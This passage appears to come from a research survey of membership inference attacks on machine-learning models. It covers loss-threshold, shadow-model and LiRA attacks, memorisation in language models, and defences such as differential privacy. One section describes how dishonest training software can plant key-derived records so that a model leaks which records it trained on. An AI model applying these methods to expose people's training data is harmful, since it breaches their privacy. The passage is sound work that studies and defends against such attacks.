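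Yeom and colleagues prove the same for any loss that can't exceed a limit B. The attacker guesses "non-member" with probability loss/B, and the attacker's advantage is the gap in average loss between non-members and members, divided by B.

The accuracy gap gives only the minimum advantage, because this attack ignores how confident the model is. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that was 99.97% accurate on training images and 87.91% on test images. Its gap guarantees an advantage of 0.12, but they measured 0.22.

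A model can therefore become more accurate and leak more at the same time if further training lowers its training error by more than its test error.

Benign overfitting also harms privacy. Suppose 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, and a model fits all of them but predicts the correct label everywhere else. Its test error on equally noisy labels is 10%, the lowest possible, yet the attack has an advantage of 0.10. All of this advantage comes from the mislabelled records, because the model outputs a wrong label only if it trained on that record. Anyone who knows the recorded label can therefore tell whether a mislabelled record was in the training data.

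### Attacks on regression models

In regression, the attacker compares the size of the model's error on a record with its typical errors on training data and on fresh data. Yeom and colleagues analyze the case where both kinds of error are normally distributed with mean zero. If the standard deviation is twice as large on fresh data, the best attack guesses "member" whenever the size of the error is below 1.36 training standard deviations. This attack labels 83% of training records and 50% of fresh ones as members, which gives it an advantage of about 0.32.

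An attacker who knows only the training error, which is often published with the model, can use one standard deviation of that error as the cut-off. This correctly identifies 68% of training points and mistakes 38% of other points for training points, an advantage of 0.30.

They tested the theory with ridge regression and decision trees on gene-expression data, warfarin doses and film ratings. Attackers who knew both standard deviations did about as well as the formula predicted. Those who knew only the training error did better than predicted, because the training errors clustered more tightly around zero than they would in a normal distribution.

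### The first experiments on neural networks

Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference against machine-learning models in 2017, using a method that required more computation. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target model. Since they knew which records each shadow model had trained on, they could train another model to recognise training records from the shadow models' outputs. They then applied this model to the target's outputs.

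The attack by Yeom and colleagues needed one query per record and no shadow models. It guessed "member" if a record's loss was below the model's average training loss. The table compares the precision of the two attacks, the share of "member" guesses that are right. Random guessing would give 50%. Both attacks found over 99% of the members.

| Dataset | One query | Shadow models |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50.5% | 51.7% |
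| CIFAR-10 | 69.4% | 72–74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | over 99% |

The simple attack did almost as well on the first two datasets as the one that needs more computation. Both attacks did well on CIFAR-100, where the networks overfit heavily, but barely beat chance on MNIST, where there was little overfitting. Yeom and colleagues trained each CIFAR network on only 7,500 images, which makes a large gap between training and test performance likely.

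### Can a model leak without a gap?

A dishonest supplier of training software can make a model reveal which records it was trained on, regardless of the model's generalization gap. In a construction by Yeom and colleagues, the software uses secret keys to turn each training record into several random-looking inputs and labels, which it adds to the training set. An attacker with the keys recomputes the inputs and labels for a record and checks whether the model's outputs match. With ten classes and three keys, a record that wasn't in the training set passes by chance about once in a thousand times.

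On large enough networks, this attack had an advantage of at least 0.9 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while test accuracy fell by only 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points. The MNIST networks had a generalisation gap of less than 0.02, so ordinary overfitting explains almost none of the leak, although the networks had memorised the added inputs.

Long and colleagues showed that an attacker can identify some training records even when nobody has sabotaged the model. The attacker first looks for outliers, which are records unlike most others. The attacker then trains reference models without one of these records and notes how they classify it. If the target model's output would be very unusual for a model trained without that record, the attacker concludes that the target was trained on it.

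They tried this on networks that did about as well on test data as on training data. From 20,000 MNIST images they picked 16 vulnerable ones, and could infer membership in 74% of the models with a precision of 93%. The attack worked less often on other data. For five patients in a cancer dataset, it inferred membership in only 3% of the models, with a precision of 89%. For 13 people in the Adult dataset of incomes, it did so in 5% of the models, with a precision of 74%.

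On their account, exposure depends on whether a record influences the model in a way that no other record would. A strong influence isn't enough if many similar records would have had the same effect. The influence can also appear in the model's outputs for other records. For one person in the Adult data, querying the model about that person never revealed membership, but querying it about related records did so with 100% precision in about 15% of the models.

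Regularisation reduced the problem without removing it. With an ℓ2 penalty on the weights, Long and colleagues could still identify one image with 100% precision in 34% of the models.

Khalil and colleagues studied which images an attack could identify as training data, at a false-positive rate of 1%, after weight decay and dropout had raised a CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy to 91.8%. Most of these images lay at the edges of their classes on a two-dimensional map of the network's internal features. One showed a cat behind a red net, and another showed a tiny bird in a large sky. When the researchers traced which pixels had determined the network's answers, the network often seemed to have relied on incidental details such as the net.

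The evidence consists of maps and example images, so it doesn't measure how much distance from the class centre adds to the risk. The network still had a gap of 8 percentage points, though that is small for CIFAR-10. The finding does fit earlier results on rare examples, which a network can often get right only by memorising them.

### Why average accuracy is misleading

An attack can do barely better than guessing on average and still identify a few people with certainty. Suppose an attacker can identify 1% of members for certain and flips a coin for everyone else. On a set with equal numbers of members and non-members, 50.25% of the guesses are right. That average makes the model look safe, even though the attacker knows for certain that those 1% were in the training data.

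Real attackers also face far more non-members than members. If a share p of the candidates are members, the precision is

p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR).

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) uses p = 10% to judge published attacks, including LiRA (Carlini et al., 2022). The table compares LiRA's reported results on CIFAR-10 with those of the attack that only checks whether the answer is right, on a model with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy.

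| | Right answer means "member" | LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 100% | 2.2% |
| False-positive rate | 80% | 0.001% |
| Advantage | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Correct guesses on a balanced set | 60% | 51% |
| Precision if 10% are members | 12% | 99.6% |

The first attack has ten times LiRA's advantage, but being flagged by it barely raises a person's probability of being a member above the initial 10%. LiRA misses nearly all members, but the people it flags are almost always members. Researchers therefore now report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can be too high. At that rate, another attack in the review found 1.5% of CIFAR-10 members, so its precision is only 62.5% when 10% of the candidates are members.

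LiRA gets this precision by setting a separate standard for each record. It trains some models with the record and some without, and fits a bell curve to each group's confidence in the right answer. Suppose the confidence scores for an unusual image average 5 with it and 1 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model's score is 4.5, that score is about 400 times as likely if the image was in the training data as if it wasn't. For an ordinary image the averages might be 5.2 and 5, and then no plausible score is strong evidence either way. A single cut-off for all records would classify a score of 4.5 the same way for both images, even though it is strong evidence of membership only for the first.

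### How serious is the threat?

Some researchers think the danger to models in real use is small. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos's *SoK* (2023) tested attackers who already knew whether each of thousands of records had been used in training and could learn from them. Against a CIFAR-10 network with 100% training and 92.4% test accuracy, these attackers were right at most 55.4% of the time on average, and 58% at best. Other architectures and datasets gave similar results, and deeper networks leaked no more than shallow ones.

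These attackers saw only the model's confidence scores, not each record's true class. An attacker who knew the class could have reached 53.8% accuracy just by checking whether the model's answer was right, so the results are about what one would expect from the gap. But Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos measured average accuracy on balanced sets, which barely changes when a few records are fully exposed. They accept that outliers are at risk and suggest that developers can detect and remove them. In medical data, that could mean leaving out patients with rare conditions, whom the model may most need to learn about.

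They also point out that Long and colleagues' attack threatens very few records, counting one in MNIST and seven in Adult. The 2018 paper reports 16 and 13, but both sets of counts are a tiny share of the data.

Jebreel and colleagues make a broader case. They examined 61 combinations of attack and dataset from 13 influential papers, and asked whether each attack worked under realistic conditions:

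- The target's accuracy gap was at most 10 percentage points in only 10 of the 37 cases where they could tell.
- Its accuracy was within 5% of the best published result in 12 of 50 cases.
- The attack was reliable in 16 of the 61 cases, which required a precision of at least 95% with 10% members.
- Eight of the 13 attacks were expensive, mostly because they required training two or more extra models.

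No attack met all four conditions on any dataset. Long and colleagues' attack on MNIST came close, since the networks were 99% accurate on both training and test images, but it required 50 extra models.

The first two results are a fair criticism of the field. Many CIFAR-100 targets got most of their test images wrong, and attacks on such networks are weak evidence about products that people use. The reliability condition is also sensible, but the cost condition is much less convincing. Fifty small digit classifiers take little compute to train, and how much an attacker will spend depends on the value of the secret. Jebreel and colleagues also couldn't determine the target's gap in 24 of the 61 cases, and missing data can't count as reassurance.

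One reliable attack in the review targeted a CIFAR-10 network with a 7.5-point gap between training and test accuracy. The attack identified 2.1% of the training examples with no false positives. It failed the review's accuracy condition because the network's test accuracy was 92.4%, while the best published result was 99.5%, but that seems a weak reason to dismiss it.

Jebreel and colleagues argue that membership can reveal a private attribute with certainty only if the training set covers a whole population, in which case everyone's membership is already known. This argument applies when the attacker wants to infer an unknown attribute from a partial description, but not when someone's presence in the dataset is itself the secret, as with a patient in an addiction programme, a case they also mention.

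LiRA requires the attacker to have reference data much like the target model's training data, and false positives increase when the match is poor. There is also evidence that the records an attack flags can change when developers retrain the model. This makes published lists of "vulnerable records" less meaningful, but it doesn't protect people whose records the released version exposes.

### Language models

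Membership inference is difficult against large language models, at least for text that appeared once in pre-training. Jebreel and colleagues cite two studies in which attacks on large models trained on broad data barely beat guessing. This is expected if the attacks depend on a gap between a model's performance on training text and on new text, since a model that sees most of its text only once has little chance to develop that gap.

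Stronger attacks do somewhat better. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the LiRA attack against models with up to 1 billion parameters. The attack clearly beat chance, but in practical settings it ranked a training text above an unseen one less than 70% of the time.

A model's limited capacity helps to explain why overfitted models reveal their training data. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so anything the models stored was memorised. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1 billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. If trained on 20 billion tokens, it would have only 0.18 bits per token, far too little to memorise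 most of the text.

Memorisation again varies widely around the average. If compressed English takes about one bit per character, 3.6 billion bits could hold over three million passages of 1,000 characters each. Which passages a model memorises depends heavily on repetition. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal et al., 2022) found that a sequence occurring ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one occurring once. Removing duplicates therefore protects privacy as well as generalisation.

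Rare wording can also expose training data. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos describe an attack on text-generating models that identified people whose messages contained unusual words. The memorisation showed in how highly the model ranked those words as possible continuations, not in its test accuracy.

Fine-tuning is probably the greater risk, because developers often fine-tune on small private datasets for several epochs. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, Olmo3-7B had a much higher loss on unseen solutions than on its training solutions after many epochs, so an attacker who could measure the loss should be able to separate the two easily. But an attack such as LiRA would also need reference data similar to the training data, which is hard to find when the dataset is private.

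### Defences and differential privacy

Methods that narrow the gap between training and test performance usually also reduce leakage of training data. Khalil and colleagues compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10 and on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes.

| Defence | Purchase100: test accuracy | Purchase100: advantage | CIFAR-10: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: advantage |
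|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 0.14 | 87.9% | 0.22 |
| Early stopping | 89.6% | 0.10 | 87.9% | 0.22 |
| Mild weight decay | 89.3% | 0.07 | 91.5% | 0.19 |
| Mild weight decay and 25% dropout | 87.1% | 0.04 | 91.8% | 0.15 |
| Strong weight decay | 76.2% | 0.02 | 59.7% | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing | 88.5% | 0.16 | 86.5% | 0.37 |
| Differential privacy | 61.2% | 0.01 | 59.6% | 0.01 |

Mild regularisation improved both accuracy and privacy on CIFAR-10. Strong weight decay nearly eliminated the measured leak by making the network underfit. Label smoothing made the leak worse, perhaps because the softened labels left a recognisable pattern in the outputs for training records. Label smoothing had slightly improved resistance to altered images in adversarial training, so a defence against one attack can make another attack more effective.

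Khalil and colleagues also tried to hide the leak after training by blending the scores for each input with those of a typical member of the predicted class. This cut the attacker's advantage against the best CIFAR-10 network from 0.15 to 0.08 without changing the network's accuracy. The network's accuracy gap is also 0.08, so the method seems to have removed the leak from the confidence scores but not what an attacker can infer from whether a prediction is correct.

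Differential privacy limits the influence of each record by design. A training method satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible models,

P[the model from D is in O] ≤ e^ε · P[the model from D′ is in O] + δ.

In differential privacy, a small ε means that adding or replacing one person's record hardly changes which models are likely to result. The δ term allows a small chance of exceeding that limit. To limit each record's effect, developers usually cap the length of each example's gradient and add random noise to the total at every training step. If the cap is 1, an outlier's gradient of length 50 is scaled down to 1, so the outlier can't change the weights more than an ordinary record can, and the noise masks its remaining influence.

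The definition caps every membership attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. With δ = 0, the set of models that make an attacker say "member" can be at most e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. Therefore

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR.

Since the FPR can't exceed 1, the advantage is at most e^ε − 1, the bound Yeom and colleagues prove. Applying the definition to "non-member" guesses as well gives a tighter limit of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is about 0.05 for ε = 0.1.

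Khalil and colleagues used ε = 2.38 on Purchase100, for which the tighter limit on the attacker's advantage is 0.83. This guarantees little protection on average, but for an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the same ε limits the true-positive rate to about 0.011%, ignoring δ. LiRA reached 2.2% on the unprotected CIFAR-10 network, about 200 times that limit. Differential privacy is thus most useful against attacks that confidently identify individuals' records in the training data.

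The method lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on Purchase100 and 28 on CIFAR-10, and made training take two to three times as long. Khalil and colleagues note that it is hard to tune, so a more careful set-up might lose less accuracy. On CIFAR-10, strong weight decay had nearly the same accuracy and measured advantage, but without a guarantee. The comparison used simple attacks and judged them by their average success, so the table can't show whether weight decay also protected the outliers.

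### Do adversarially trained models leak more?

Adversarial training can increase leakage because it tends to produce a much larger gap between training and test accuracy on attacked inputs than on clean ones. An attacker can exploit this by searching for an adversarial change to a record and guessing "member" if the search fails. By the same argument as before, the attacker's advantage equals the model's accuracy on attacked training records minus its accuracy on attacked test records.

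Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classifies about 87% of clean test images correctly, so checking its answer on a clean image gives an attacker an advantage of at most 0.13 in telling whether that image was in the training set. Checking its answer on an adversarially perturbed version gives an advantage of about 0.5, because the gap between training and test accuracy is much larger under attack. For this second check, the attacker needs the image's true class and either the model's gradients or a way to search for perturbations without them.

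*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) reports that defences against adversarial examples raised the advantage of membership inference attacks to as much as 4.5 times its level under ordinary training.

A privacy test that uses only clean inputs could miss the extra leakage from adversarial training. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training left the gap between training and test performance on clean images almost unchanged, so the simplest attack would not have revealed an increase. Robust overfitting should increase the leakage further, since it widens the gap on attacked images. Stopping training when the adversarial error on held-out data is lowest should therefore limit both the leakage and the loss of robustness, although a large gap can remain even then.
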